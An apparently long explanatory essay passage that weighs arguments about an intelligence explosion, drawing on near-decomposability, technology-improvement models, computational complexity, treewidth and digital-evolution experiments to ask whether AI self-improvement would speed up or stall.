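In a nearly decomposable system, parts interact mostly within their own groups. Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room evens out within hours, almost regardless of what happens in the other rooms, but the whole building takes days. During those days, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the process, because a room affects its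 neighbours only through its average temperature. Someone designing one part of a nearly decomposable system can likewise ignore most of the detail in the rest.

Simon acknowledged that very few conceivable systems have this property, but he thought it was common in nature because systems with stable intermediate forms can arise quickly. He argued that if smaller forms already exist in large numbers, assembly time grows with the number of levels, which rises much more slowly than the number of parts. If each level combines ten units from the level below, a thousand parts need three levels and a million need six. This theory is about as favourable to the decomposability argument as any could be, and experiments on digital evolution can test part of it.

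However, Simon also thought the world might look nearly decomposable partly because people fail to notice or understand the systems that are not. If so, the problems that science has solved are a biased sample, and the ones that remain may divide less neatly. Even if a problem divides well, one of its pieces may be of a kind that no known method solves quickly in the worst case.

### A model of trial and error

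Simon's examples compare extremes. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models the range between them. In the model, a technology consists of n parts, each with its own cost. A part can also be a step in a process, such as moving a box across a room, which a factory might do first with a forklift and later with a conveyor belt. Changing one part affects the parts that depend on it. Engineers record these dependencies in a design structure matrix, a grid with a mark for each dependency.

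Each attempt at improvement has four steps.

1. Pick a part at random.
2. Find the parts that depend on it.
3. Draw a new random cost for the chosen part and for each part that depends on it.
4. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than before, and otherwise go back to the old ones.

In the simplest case, there is only one part, and each attempt to improve it draws a new cost uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If the present cost is c, the new cost is lower with probability c, and a successful attempt lowers the cost by c/2 on average. The expected gain per attempt is therefore c²/2. As the cost falls, successes become rarer and smaller. After t attempts the average cost is 1/(1 + t), so in the long run, halving it requires doubling the total number of attempts.

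Now suppose each change affects d parts, including the chosen one, and those parts have a combined cost of C. An attempt succeeds only if the new costs add up to less than C. For small C, the chance of this is C^d divided by d × (d − 1) × … × 1. When C is 0.1, the chance is 1 in 10 for one part, 1 in 200 for two and 1 in 6,000 for three. Halving C divides the chance by two for one part, by four for two and by eight for three.

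Parts can also differ in how hard they are to improve. The model expresses this with a number γ (gamma), where the chance of drawing a cost below c is proportional to c^γ. If γ is 2, halving the target makes a success four times rarer even for a single part. With d parts, the chance of success falls in proportion to C^(γd), and the size of a typical success is proportional to C. The average change per attempt is therefore proportional to −C^(γd + 1), and solving this gives

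C ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

When parts differ in how many others they affect, the formula uses d*, the design complexity, in place of d. The table shows what the formula implies in the long run when γ is 1.

| d* | Attempts needed to halve the cost | Cost after doubling the attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | 50% |
| 2 | 4 times | 71% |
| 3 | 8 times | 79% |
| 5 | 32 times | 87% |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 93% |

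The number of parts, n, does not appear in the exponent. A machine with a thousand parts takes longer to settle into this pattern than one with ten, but if d* and γ are the same for both, their costs eventually fall with the same exponent. "Complexity" here means how many parts have to change together, so a machine with many parts can still have low complexity.

Hanson compared minds to cities, whose parts "depend intricately on each other", and concluded that both improve best gradually. The LessWrong post *The greater a technology's complexity, the more slowly it improves?* quotes this comparison and applies the model to intelligence. Hanson's conclusion requires that changing one part of a mind usually means changing many others, which the comparison does not establish. Most people in a city deal with only a few of its other residents, and Simon considered social systems to be strong examples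 of near-decomposability. If minds are like cities in this respect, their size is no reason to expect slow improvement.

The formula quantifies Kruel's condition for an explosion, that ability must grow faster than the distance to the next discovery. If each halving of cost lets a system make more attempts per day, the number of daily attempts must grow by a factor of more than 2^(γd*) with each halving. When γ is 1, the number must more than double if d* is 1, grow more than eightfold if d* is 3, and grow more than a thousandfold if d* is 10.

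### Bottlenecks and sudden jumps

Finding d* requires considering every way a part can improve. Suppose redesigning a car's engine means changing five parts at once, including the engine itself, while redesigning the fuel pump means changing only the pump and the engine. Engineers can then improve the engine by redesigning the pump, which changes only two parts. The engine's figure is therefore 2, the size of the smallest group of changes that includes it. Every part has such a figure, and d* is the largest of them, because the part that improves most slowly eventually accounts for most of the remaining cost.

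A part that affects many others is therefore not always a bottleneck. By the same reasoning, simplifying most of a design does not raise the long-run rate of improvement if one part still cannot be changed without changing nine others.

McNerney and colleagues simulated three designs with seven parts each, 50,000 times per design. In one, four parts shared the highest figure, 2, and the total cost fell fairly steadily. In another, one part had a figure of 4 and the next slowest had 2. That design's cost stayed almost flat for long periods, then dropped sharply whenever a rare attempt on the slowest part succeeded.

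Hanson said that lumpy innovations could change his mind, but these drops make such innovations harder to interpret. In the simulations, large drops occur without any general insight, when one awkward part finally improves in a way that helps no other product. A sudden gain in an AI system is therefore weak evidence for broadly useful insights unless the same idea also improves other systems.

### What the model leaves out

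Attempts in the model are random, but McNerney and colleagues note that an intelligent designer should do better by using science and past designs. They also write that γ partly reflects how well inventors find improvements, so better researchers could change the rate of progress. If d* is 10 and better AI researchers lower γ from 1 to 0.5, halving the cost takes 32 times as many attempts instead of 1,024. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion could accept the model and argue that γ will keep falling. The model cannot show whether it will, because γ is fixed.

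The model also leaves out dead ends. Each attempt draws new costs without regard to the current design, so a large improvement is always possible, however unlikely. Real designers often change one thing at a time. The biologist Stuart Kauffman studied that situation with his NK model, in which a design has N parts and the contribution of each part depends on K others. If K is zero, changing one part at a time always leads to the best design. If every part depends on all the others, each change effectively gives the whole design a new random score. With twenty parts that can each take two forms, there are 1,048,576 designs, and each has a 1 in 21 chance of scoring higher than all twenty designs that differ from it by one part. On average, about 50,000 designs therefore can't be improved by any single change, and nearly all of them are worse than the best one. To improve on such a design, a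 designer has to change several parts at once or temporarily accept a worse one.

The model also doesn't cover transfer between technologies. It describes people improving one technology without using anything they learned elsewhere. A high d* would mean that improvements are hard to find, but an improvement that someone found could still be useful in many other products. The model therefore concerns premise 4 of the decomposability argument, about how hard it is to combine parts, and doesn't test premise 2, about whether parts recur.

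### Comparisons with real technologies

To compare their curve with historical data, McNerney and colleagues fitted curves of the same form to the costs of coal plants, ethanol, solar cells and transistors. They also pointed out that costs in many industries fall to about 80% of their previous level each time total production doubles, which is what the formula gives when γd* is 3.

This is not a strong test, because the model has two unknown numbers and any pair whose product is 3 gives the same curve. The curve could come from three parts that must change together, or from parts that change independently but are each hard to improve. Total production is also only a stand-in for the number of attempts at improvement, which nobody records. McNerney and colleagues proposed a better test but did not carry it out. They suggested calculating d* from the design structure matrices of many technologies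 and checking whether those with higher values improved more slowly.

Basnet and Magee (2017) wanted to test the same prediction in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, but they found only one publicly available matrix for a technology whose rate of improvement they knew, so they used patents instead. For each of 27 technologies, they took about 100 of the most-cited patents and counted six words that often signal a conflict between parts, including "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome". The technologies had improved by between 3% and 65% a year. Technologies whose patents used these words less often tended to improve faster, with a correlation of 0.56 between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count. If the two were unrelated, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about twice in a thousand tries.

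A correlation of 0.56 accounts for about a third of the variation, and the word count is a rough measure. When Basnet and Magee read sixty patents closely, "failure" signalled an interaction in 72% of its uses and "overcome" in 98%. They dropped "problem" because it did so only 58% of the time. More seriously, other factors may explain the correlation. The technologies with the highest counts included aircraft, flywheels and milling machines, while MRI and CT scanners were among the lowest. Older mechanical technologies may have improved slowly because they were closer to physical limits or attracted less research money, and their patents may mention more failures for the same reasons. The result supports the direction of the effect, but it does not confirm the formula and can't show how much faster a given technology would improve if engineers made its parts less dependent on each other.

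### Making the parts more independent

In the model, lowering d* greatly reduces the number of attempts needed to cut costs. With γ at 1, cutting costs to a tenth requires the total number of attempts to grow 1,000-fold when d* is 3, but only 100-fold when d* is 2. Jessika Trancik, an energy researcher who helped create the model, told MIT News in 2011 that engineers might eventually "design for rapid innovation" by choosing how the parts of a system connect. In the same article, the economist Koen Frenken suggested that companies should spend research money on simplifying existing technologies as well as on inventing new ones.

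Software developers have tried to reduce the dependencies between parts. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* used design structure matrices to compare dependencies in the Linux operating system and the Mozilla web browser, and followed Mozilla through a redesign that its developers intended to make it more modular. Showing that fewer dependencies lead to faster improvement, as the formula implies, would also require measuring how fast the product improved before and after the redesign.

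Physics limits how far some redesigns can reduce interaction between parts. Basnet and Magee describe an argument by the engineering researcher Daniel Whitney that computer chips are easier to divide than machines such as engines. Chips process information at very low power, so designers can make one component have almost no effect on the next. A machine that transmits a lot of power wastes much of it unless its components are closely matched, and matching them makes them depend on each other. High power also causes side effects such as heat, and limits on weight and space push designers to give one component several jobs.

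Whitney's argument implies that AI systems should be closer to chips because they process information, but engineers don't design most of what is inside a neural network. Training adjusts its millions or billions of internal numbers together, and nothing in the process requires those numbers to form separate groups. The training code, the data and the network's general layout are easier to treat as separate parts. The value of d* for an AI system would therefore depend on which parts one counted. McNerney and colleagues mention the same problem for ordinary machines, where a matrix of whole subsystems and a matrix of individual components generally give different values.

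### An AI system that redesigns itself

*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi 2023, translated from a 2018 paper in Japanese) applies near-decomposability to self-improvement. Takahashi asks whether a system with a fixed amount of computing power could design another that is faster or more capable than itself. If the system's architecture is nearly decomposable, it can divide the search for a better design into searches that are smaller by orders of magnitude. Some would look for improvements inside individual modules, and others for better ways of connecting the modules. Each module corresponds to a dial in the example of the safe with clicking dials.

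Takahashi adds that nobody has tested the hypothesis that a system with human-level ability or more can have such a design, or whether the wiring of the human brain is nearly decomposable. AI has advanced a great deal since 2018, but a capable system doesn't confirm the hypothesis unless someone can improve one part of it without redoing the others. A system can perform well even if its parts are thoroughly entangled.

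Researchers could measure part of this by taking ten changes to an AI system that each improve its performance by 2% when made alone, and making all ten together. If the changes are independent, the combined gain should be about 22%. A much smaller gain would mean that the changes interfere with or duplicate each other, and researchers could tell which by testing them in pairs. The test would have to include large changes as well as small ones, because small changes may combine as if they were independent even in a system whose parts depend heavily on each other.

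Even a nearly decomposable system could improve only as fast as it can find out whether a change works. Takahashi expects the upper limit on the speed of self-improvement to depend closely on how quickly the system can predict the effect of a design change, and he notes that evolutionary methods are similarly limited by how long simulations take. If the only way to judge a new module is to rebuild and test the whole system, feedback comes only once every part is in place.

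## Whether problems get harder faster than solvers get better

Simon's thief needs only about 500 attempts because each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting. For many important problems, nobody has found a similar signal that works in every case. Some critics conclude that a much more intelligent system would solve only slightly larger problems than people can, so self-improvement would soon stall.

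### Problems without a known shortcut

Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Some problems stay easy even for huge numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of Euclid's method for checking whether two numbers share a factor. The number of steps is proportional to the logarithm of the numbers, so squaring them only doubles the number of steps.

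The satisfiability problem, or SAT, seems to be much harder. The task is to determine whether a set of true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, such as "A or B must be true". A hundred variables have about 10^30 possible settings, and each additional variable doubles that number.

However, checking a proposed setting is quick. Problems whose solutions are quick to check form the class NP, and those that are quick to solve form the class P. "Quick" means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. SAT is NP-hard, and so are many problems in planning and scheduling. If P = NP, every problem in NP has a quick method. Nobody has proved or disproved that P = NP, but most researchers think it is false.

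A fast method for an NP-hard problem such as SAT would give fast methods for every problem in NP. It would help in more fields than calculus did, but no such method exists if P ≠ NP. Smaller improvements to SAT solvers can still help with other problems. *SAT-Driven Exact Treewidth via Safe Separators and Structure-Aware Encodings* (Krone, 2026) translates a problem about networks into SAT, so that progress in SAT solvers directly helps solve it. The solver is a reusable part in this case, although the translation also takes work.

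### Naam's square law

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Ramez Naam applies the idea of rising difficulty to the design of AI. He starts from computational chemistry. Computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s, but exact simulation is still impractical for more than a few electrons. Even with the fastest approximate methods, the work grows as the square of the system's size. Suppose the same is true of intelligence, so that building a system of level L takes L² units of design work, and a designer of ability A can do A units. Then

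L² = A, so L = √A

A designer of ability 2 can build a system of ability only √2, or 1.41, which is about 70% of its own ability, the figure Naam gave in the original version of his post. But by the same rule, a human team of ability 1 could never have built the system of ability 2. The essayist Gwern Branwen adds in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the system could copy itself, so its successor need not be any worse.

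Naam corrects the figures in an updated post. If a team of ability 1 built a system of ability 2, the rule must be L = 2√A, where A is the builder's ability and L is the ability of the system it builds. The next system reaches 2.83, a gain of about 40%, and the one after reaches 3.36, a gain of 19%. Ability approaches 4, twice that of the first AI system. Naam concludes that there is no takeoff unless difficulty grows linearly or very nearly so.

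The height of the ceiling depends on the exponent. The table uses Naam's assumption that the first system is twice as capable as the team.

| Work needed for level L | Ceiling, with the human team at 1 |
|---|---|
| L^1.1 | 2,048 |
| L^1.5 | 8 |
| L² | 4 |
| L³ | 2.8 |

Gains shrink from one generation to the next in every row, but in the first row the system still ends up about two thousand times above the team. So a system can far surpass people even if its gains level off.

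The calculation also assumes that every design starts from scratch. A system at level 3.36 has to pay the full price of its successor, although it already has a working design for its own level. If it pays only for the difference, the rule becomes

(new level)² − (old level)² = 4 × old level

The levels are then 2, 3.46, 5.09 and 6.80, and later generations gain almost 2 points each. The levels no longer approach a ceiling, and progress is steady but not explosive. Whether Naam's systems stop improving therefore depends on premise 3 of the decomposability argument, that reusing a solved part takes less work than solving it did.

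Naam also assumes that resources stay fixed. If every design starts from scratch, ability can still double each generation as long as the computing power or time for design also doubles. The tenth AI system in the series would need 1,024 times what the human team used. Gwern replies that a capable system could obtain more computing power. That is plausible for some number of doublings, but it makes the loop depend on how fast people can build chips and power plants.

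Naam uses a single number for both how hard a system is to build and how much design work it can do, but these could grow at different rates. If a system at twice the level is four times as hard to build but also does four times as much design work, the two increases cancel and every generation is twice as able as the last. We can't infer either rate for AI from chemistry.

Naam's other example is Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, then used those to design the next ones. The doubling time for chip performance stayed roughly constant. This counts against an automatic explosion, but it also fits poorly with a ceiling, since repeated doubling is exponential growth. Intel's spending rose over the same period, so its record doesn't show how fast chips would have improved with fixed resources.

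### Whether an explosion requires P = NP

Chalmers's step from AI to AI+ relied on methods that people can easily extend. In *Theorem (informal statement)* (2012), Drew McDermott claimed that no such methods exist unless P = NP. His definition of "extendible" was demanding, since each improvement had to produce a program that could quickly solve every problem up to a given size in an NP-hard class, and that size had to grow with each step.

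Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon agreed that P probably doesn't equal NP, but answered that an intelligence explosion doesn't require a program to solve every large NP-hard problem quickly. People can't do that either, and the program only has to improve itself until it vastly outperforms them. According to Muehlhauser, McDermott accepted this answer.

Chalmers replied that his argument needs methods that extend only a little way, from AI to AI+, because later systems would find new methods. McDermott could still doubt that existing methods extend even that far, but a theorem about problems of unlimited size can't settle whether they do.

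Chalmers gave a similar answer to Selmer Bringsjord, who argued that a machine can never create one that belongs to a higher class of computing power. The enormous differences in intelligence between mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein could all fit within the ordinary class, and so could the gap between AI and AI++. Chalmers saw no good reason in Bringsjord's argument to think that any of them is near the top of that class.

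The computer scientist Toby Walsh noted in 2016 that no improvement in performance makes an undecidable problem decidable, and he shared McDermott's worry about shrinking gains. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that a superintelligent system doesn't have to solve undecidable problems, and that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as in the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …. This is correct, but the sum takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20. A system that improved this way could keep improving without limit, but it would never undergo an intelligence explosion.

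### Worst cases, typical cases and small advantages

The complexity objection, as Gwern restates it, is that most tasks an intelligent system faces are NP-hard or worse, so even the best system can solve only slightly larger versions of them than its rivals can. The extra rewards for doing so are also slight and never add up to much. Gwern thinks each of these claims is false or doubtful.

NP-hardness concerns methods that give an exact answer in every case, including the worst. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is NP-hard, but people have solved cases with up to 85,900 cities exactly. By 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. For a shipping company, an answer that close is nearly as good as the exact one.

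People can also make a problem easier by changing it. A warehouse robot that navigates badly does much better once someone paints lines on the floor. Naam mentioned protein folding as a hard problem for computers. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later predicted the shapes of many proteins accurately by learning from shapes biologists had already measured, without needing to simulate the physics exactly. This success weakens Naam's analogy, though it depended on decades of laboratory data.

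Gwern's point about constant factors is weaker for some problems than for others. Complexity classes leave out how fast a particular program or chip runs, and good engineering can make a large difference. A system that is a million times faster can handle problems a thousand times as large if the work grows as n², but only about twenty more variables if it grows as 2^n. Speed therefore helps little with truly exponential problems, where the argument depends on the other replies.

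Small advantages can still bring large rewards. Gwern compares the chess program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating is 2882. Based on these ratings, Komodo would win about 94% of single games, ignoring draws, and 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, a shipping company that cuts its costs by 1% or 2% may gain a large advantage if its profits are only a few percent of its revenue.

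According to a *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and the prediction of weather and oil reserves. But each additional 400 rating points in chess multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds, and neither scale is obviously the right measure of intelligence. Thorstad's evidence does show that each equal step in rating takes more computing power than the last, which matters if the supply of computing power grows slowly.

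Gwern therefore refutes the claim that complexity theory rules out an intelligence explosion, but he doesn't show that the problems in AI research are among the easy cases.

### How many variables a solver must consider together

How hard a problem is to solve depends a lot on how its variables interact. For example, a problem might have 100 yes-or-no variables in a row, with each condition involving only two adjacent variables. A solver can take the second variable and note, for each of its two settings, whether any setting of the first is compatible with it. It can then discard the first variable and use its notes to do the same for the third, and so on down the row. This method, called dynamic programming, takes about 400 steps, whereas trying every combination could take about 10^30 attempts.

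Treewidth extends the idea to other patterns. One arranges the variables in overlapping groups that form a tree, under two rules:

1. Variables that appear in the same condition must appear together in at least one group.
2. The groups that contain a given variable must form a connected part of the tree.

The width of an arrangement is one less than the size of its largest group, and the treewidth, w, is the smallest width of any arrangement. A solver that goes through the tree has to try every setting of at most w + 1 variables at a time, so a problem with n variables takes about n × 2^(w+1) steps.

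| Treewidth of a problem with 100 variables | Steps |
|---|---|
| 1 (a row) | 400 |
| 5 | 6,400 |
| 10 (a ten-by-ten grid) | 204,800 |
| 50 | 2.3 × 10^17 |

Doubling the number of variables doubles the work, but so does raising the treewidth by one. A solver that becomes about a thousand times faster can handle a thousand times as many variables at the same treewidth, but only a treewidth ten higher with the same number of variables. Naam's pessimism is therefore justified for problems whose treewidth grows with their size, and Gwern's optimism is justified for those whose treewidth stays low.

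A problem with high treewidth isn't always hard, because it may have a "backdoor", a small set of variables such that once the solver sets them, the remaining problem is easy. Suppose eight of the 100 variables form a backdoor, and the other 92 have a treewidth of 5 whatever values those eight take. The solver tries all 256 settings of the eight and takes about 5,900 steps on each, or about 1.5 million steps in total. *Strong Backdoors to Bounded Treewidth SAT* (2012) reports that real-world problems tend to have small backdoors.

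The solver also has to find the structure before it can use it. Krone notes that computing treewidth exactly is NP-hard. *Solving SAT via Treewidth Backdoors in Linear Time* (2026) presents a method that finds certain backdoors in time proportional to the size of the problem, but the number of cases it may have to examine grows exponentially with the size of the backdoor.

### Whether practical problems have helpful structure

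SAT solvers often work surprisingly fast on industrial problems, perhaps because those problems are nearly decomposable. As partial support, *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016) found that the variables in industrial problems form clear groups, while those in randomly generated problems do not. But the solvers tended to break up these groups as they worked, and developers have used this to make solvers faster. The solvers evidently do more than solve each group separately.

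*On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (Mull, Fremont and Seshia, 2016) proved that problems with good community structure are still NP-hard. It also showed that most random problems from a model designed to imitate industrial ones require exponentially long proofs in the proof system that leading solvers rely on, even when the problems have relatively few, strongly separated groups. Clear groups therefore can't fully explain why solvers succeed on industrial problems, which may have some other helpful structure that the model leaves out.

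Low treewidth doesn't fully explain it either. *Local Consistency and SAT-Solvers* (2014) tested several solvers on constructed problems with fairly low treewidth. Toulbar2, which was designed to exploit low treewidth, did best by far, while a version of the general solver MiniSat took more than six hours on some of the problems. A general solver can therefore fail to exploit structure that makes a problem easy for a specialised one.

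Other collections contain few problems with low treewidth. *Quantifier Elimination Meets Treewidth* (2026) examined problems about real numbers from SMT-LIB, a standard library of test problems. Only 337 of 1,753 problems with linear arithmetic, and 807 of 9,249 with nonlinear arithmetic, had even one pair of variables that did not interact directly. In the remaining 81% and 91%, every variable interacted directly with every other, so treewidth was as high as possible. However, these test problems may not represent the problems that people most need to solve.

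*Advanced Tools and Methods for Treewidth-Based Problem Solving* (2022) acknowledges that researchers still don't fully understand why SAT solvers do so well in practice. Many useful problems are far easier than the worst case, but it is hard to tell beforehand which ones. In AI research, the variables would include the choice of data, the network's architecture and the training schedule. The evidence from industrial SAT problems doesn't show how strongly those choices interact.

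### Limits on prediction and data

A solver that searches perfectly can still lack the information it needs. Weather forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they look because small errors in the initial measurements grow. If the errors double every two days, forecasting ten days further ahead with the same accuracy requires measurements 32 times as precise. Critics have cited such limits to argue that more intelligence brings little benefit beyond a certain point.

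Kaj Sotala assesses this argument in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017). He accepts that the limits are real but sees no reason to think people are close to them. He concludes that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence, and that one can't rule out AI gaining major real-world abilities in a relatively short time.

Sotala's evidence comes from research on human experts, who often avoid a long search by recognising a familiar situation. An experienced firefighter who sees a typical garage fire knows what to do without comparing every option. This kind of skill requires practice with good feedback. Sotala cites a 1992 comparison by James Shanteau in which weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters performed well, while psychiatrists, court judges and stock brokers performed badly. Shanteau attributed much of the difference to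 feedback. Forecasters repeat the same task and soon learn whether they were right. Even an AI system that excels at chess could have the same trouble in fields where results are slow or ambiguous.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Sebastian Benthall, 2015) starts from a model by Nick Bostrom in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it, divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is only linear. Naam's square law also gives linear growth when systems can reuse earlier designs, because each further point of intelligence then takes effort proportional to the level already reached.

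To find out how recalcitrance behaves, Benthall looks at prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. A system predicts by starting with some expectations and revising them in the light of data. He lists four things it could improve:

- **Accuracy of calculation.** It can't do better than a perfect calculation.
- **Speed.** Its hardware sets a limit.
- **Initial expectations.** Without data, it has no intelligent way to choose better ones.
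- **Data.** There is no fixed limit, but it has to interact with the world to get more.

Benthall concludes that a system can't get very far by rewriting its own software, and that it would mainly need better hardware and data. He admits that this isn't a decisive argument against an intelligence explosion.

Data can matter more than cleverness. For example, even a perfect reasoner needs about 9,600 flips to estimate the bias of a roughly fair coin to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Halving that margin of error takes about 38,400 flips. If each flip takes a second, a faster processor hardly shortens the process.

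But the first two limits in Benthall's list don't show how much room for improvement is left. A system whose calculations are far from perfect could improve them a great deal before reaching the limit. Benthall also restricts his argument to what a system can do alone. A system that can run experiments or buy computing power may be able to improve its data and hardware too, and a well-chosen measurement can sometimes replace thousands of coin flips.

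Experience in other fields can also reduce the amount of new data a system needs. Suppose it has studied many coins from the same mint, and this experience is as informative about a new coin as 5,000 flips would be. It then needs about 4,600 flips of the new coin instead of 9,600. If the new coin comes from a mint with different machinery, the earlier experience may be useless or even misleading.

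## Experiments in which simple solutions become parts of complex ones

The decomposability argument concerns solvers that have already solved simpler problems, whereas complexity theory mostly describes how much work a problem takes for a solver starting from scratch. Experimenters can test the argument by running the same search twice and rewarding solutions to simpler problems in only one of the runs.

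### Digital organisms

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues ran this test on computer programs that evolve. Each population started with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but do nothing else. Copying errors sometimes changed, added or deleted an instruction. A program that computed a logic function on the numbers it received ran faster and so left more copies. Nine functions increased a program's speed, from the simplest, which doubled it, to the hardest, EQU, which multiplied it by 32.

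EQU compares two strings of ones and zeros and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. The only logic instruction available was NAND, which outputs a 0 if both its inputs are 1 and a 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five NAND operations, plus instructions that move the data. The shortest program Lenski and colleagues could write for it has 19 instructions.

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
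|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tested more programs, an average of 21.5 million different ones compared with 12.2 million in the first row. Zero successes in fifty is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, which is still far below 46%.

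None of the eight simpler functions was indispensable. EQU evolved at least once under each of the 36 ways to leave out one or two of them. The drop from 46% to 34% may be due to chance, since a drop that large would occur about one time in thirteen if leaving functions out made no difference.

Lenski and colleagues also checked whether EQU used the same instructions as the simpler functions. In one population, they took the first program that could perform EQU and blanked out its 60 instructions one at a time. EQU needed 35 of them, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions. The second-to-last mutation in the line leading to that program had destroyed the ability to perform NAND and cut the rate of reproduction by more than half, but when they reversed that mutation, the program could no longer perform EQU.

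Simon's watchmaker needs finished blocks that stay intact, but in 20 of the 23 successful populations, the mutation that completed EQU broke at least one simpler function. Evolution reused old parts by converting them to a new purpose. This is still much easier than making new ones, but the converted parts are no longer available in their original form for the next problem.

The simpler functions could have helped EQU evolve by supplying instructions it needed, and the rewards for them could have helped by marking progress, as the clicks do on Simon's faulty safe. Taking away the rewards removed both kinds of help, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. One could separate them by starting a population with programs that already perform the simpler functions and rewarding only EQU. If the instructions matter more than the rewards, EQU should often evolve before mutations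 destroy the simpler functions.

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to say that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex function that simpler, useful ones could lead to. They answered that evolutionary theory requires this. That is a good answer in biology, where the theory holds that complex organs evolved from simpler useful ones, but it is less helpful for judging whether hard problems in general have useful simpler steps leading to them.

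### Circuits built from other circuits

In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004), the economist W. Brian Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak model how inventions build on earlier ones, using a simulation in which parts stay intact. The simulation starts with a single component, a NAND gate, and repeats four steps.

1. Pick up to 12 components at random from the gate and the circuits stored so far.
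2. Wire them together at random.
3. Compare the result with a list of goals, such as adding two numbers of a certain length.
4. Store the new circuit if it comes closer to one of the goals than any existing circuit, or does the same job at a lower cost.

A stored circuit then counts as one component, however many gates it contains. Within 64,000 steps, the simulation built a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers (numbers up to 255). Its list of goals had been chosen to lead up to addition. More than 10^177,554 different functions have the same number of inputs and outputs, so random wiring alone would practically never have found this one.

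Arthur and Polak then removed one goal from the list, the full adder, which adds two binary digits and a digit carried over from the previous column. After a million steps, the simulation had not even found a circuit for adding 2-bit numbers. They don't report how many runs they did for this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than Lenski's fifty failures in fifty populations. Still, the effect was much larger than in Lenski's experiment, where leaving out one simple function made little difference. This is probably because EQU can be reached in many ways, while adding long numbers requires repeating the full adder's job for every column.

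They also replaced the complicated goals with random truth tables, which lack such regularities because they assign an arbitrary output to each combination of inputs. The simulation often could not reach these goals from the usual simpler circuits. It also did less well when the intermediate goals were random truth tables. Storing solutions therefore helps when the goals share structure, but most possible functions have no more structure than a random table. As with the no free lunch theorem, its usefulness depends on whether the problems people care about are among the regular exceptions.

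Arthur and Polak already knew which simpler circuits an adder needs, so their narrow list of goals contained part of the answer and made the search faster. With a broader list, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to find a circuit that adds 4-bit numbers, although they also produced circuits for many other purposes. An AI system working on an unsolved problem would have to guess which intermediate results would be useful. Most circuits in the simulation were of little use as components, while a few were used in a great many others.

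### Goals that change but share subgoals

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon began a series of experiments in 2005 in which the goal kept changing. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) summarises the results. In one experiment, circuits of NAND gates evolved towards the fixed goal of reporting whether x differs from y and w differs from z. In other runs, the goal switched every 20 generations between this one and a version with "or" in place of "and", which needs the same two comparisons.

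Under the fixed goal, evolution typically produced compact circuits with no separable parts, such as one with 10 gates. Under the switching goals, it typically produced circuits with three modules, two to make the comparisons and one to combine the results. The example that Kashtan and colleagues show has 11 gates. The extra gate is worthwhile when the goal changes, because only a few connections need rewiring, but it has no benefit if the goal stays the same. So even when a problem can be divided into parts, a search that selects only for performance on that problem may find a solution that can't be separated into reusable parts.

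The switching goals also made evolution faster. *Varying environments can speed up evolution* (Kashtan, Noor and Alon, 2007) compared how many generations the simulations took with changing and unchanging goals. For logic circuits, the speedup grew roughly as the 0.7th power of the time evolution needed under the fixed goal. So if one goal takes ten times as long as another when both are fixed, its speedup is about five times as large, and it takes only about twice as long as the other under switching goals. But when successive goals were random and shared no subproblems, the changes usually disrupted the search and rarely sped it up.

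#### Why two goals can be easier than one

The 2009 model explains part of this with very little mathematics. Suppose a system receives two numbers and has to produce two numbers. Its first output is a times the first input plus b times the second, and evolution adjusts a and b. The first goal is to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1). For the first output, this requires

a + b = 1

Infinitely many pairs satisfy this equation. The model also charges a small cost proportional to a² + b², which is lowest when a and b are both 1/2. That solution isn't modular, because the first output depends on both inputs. The second goal is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1), which requires

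a − b = 1

The two goals provide different information about a and b, and only a = 1 and b = 0 satisfy both equations. A system that keeps switching between the goals therefore moves towards this solution, in which the first output depends only on the first input.

Under a single goal, this system quickly reaches some pair whose sum is 1, then drifts slowly towards the pair with the lowest cost. The drift takes ten times as long if the cost is a tenth as large. But the output is already almost right when the drift begins, whereas the circuit experiments measured how long it took to first reach a perfect output. The model therefore explains the appearance of modules better than it explains the speedup in the circuits.

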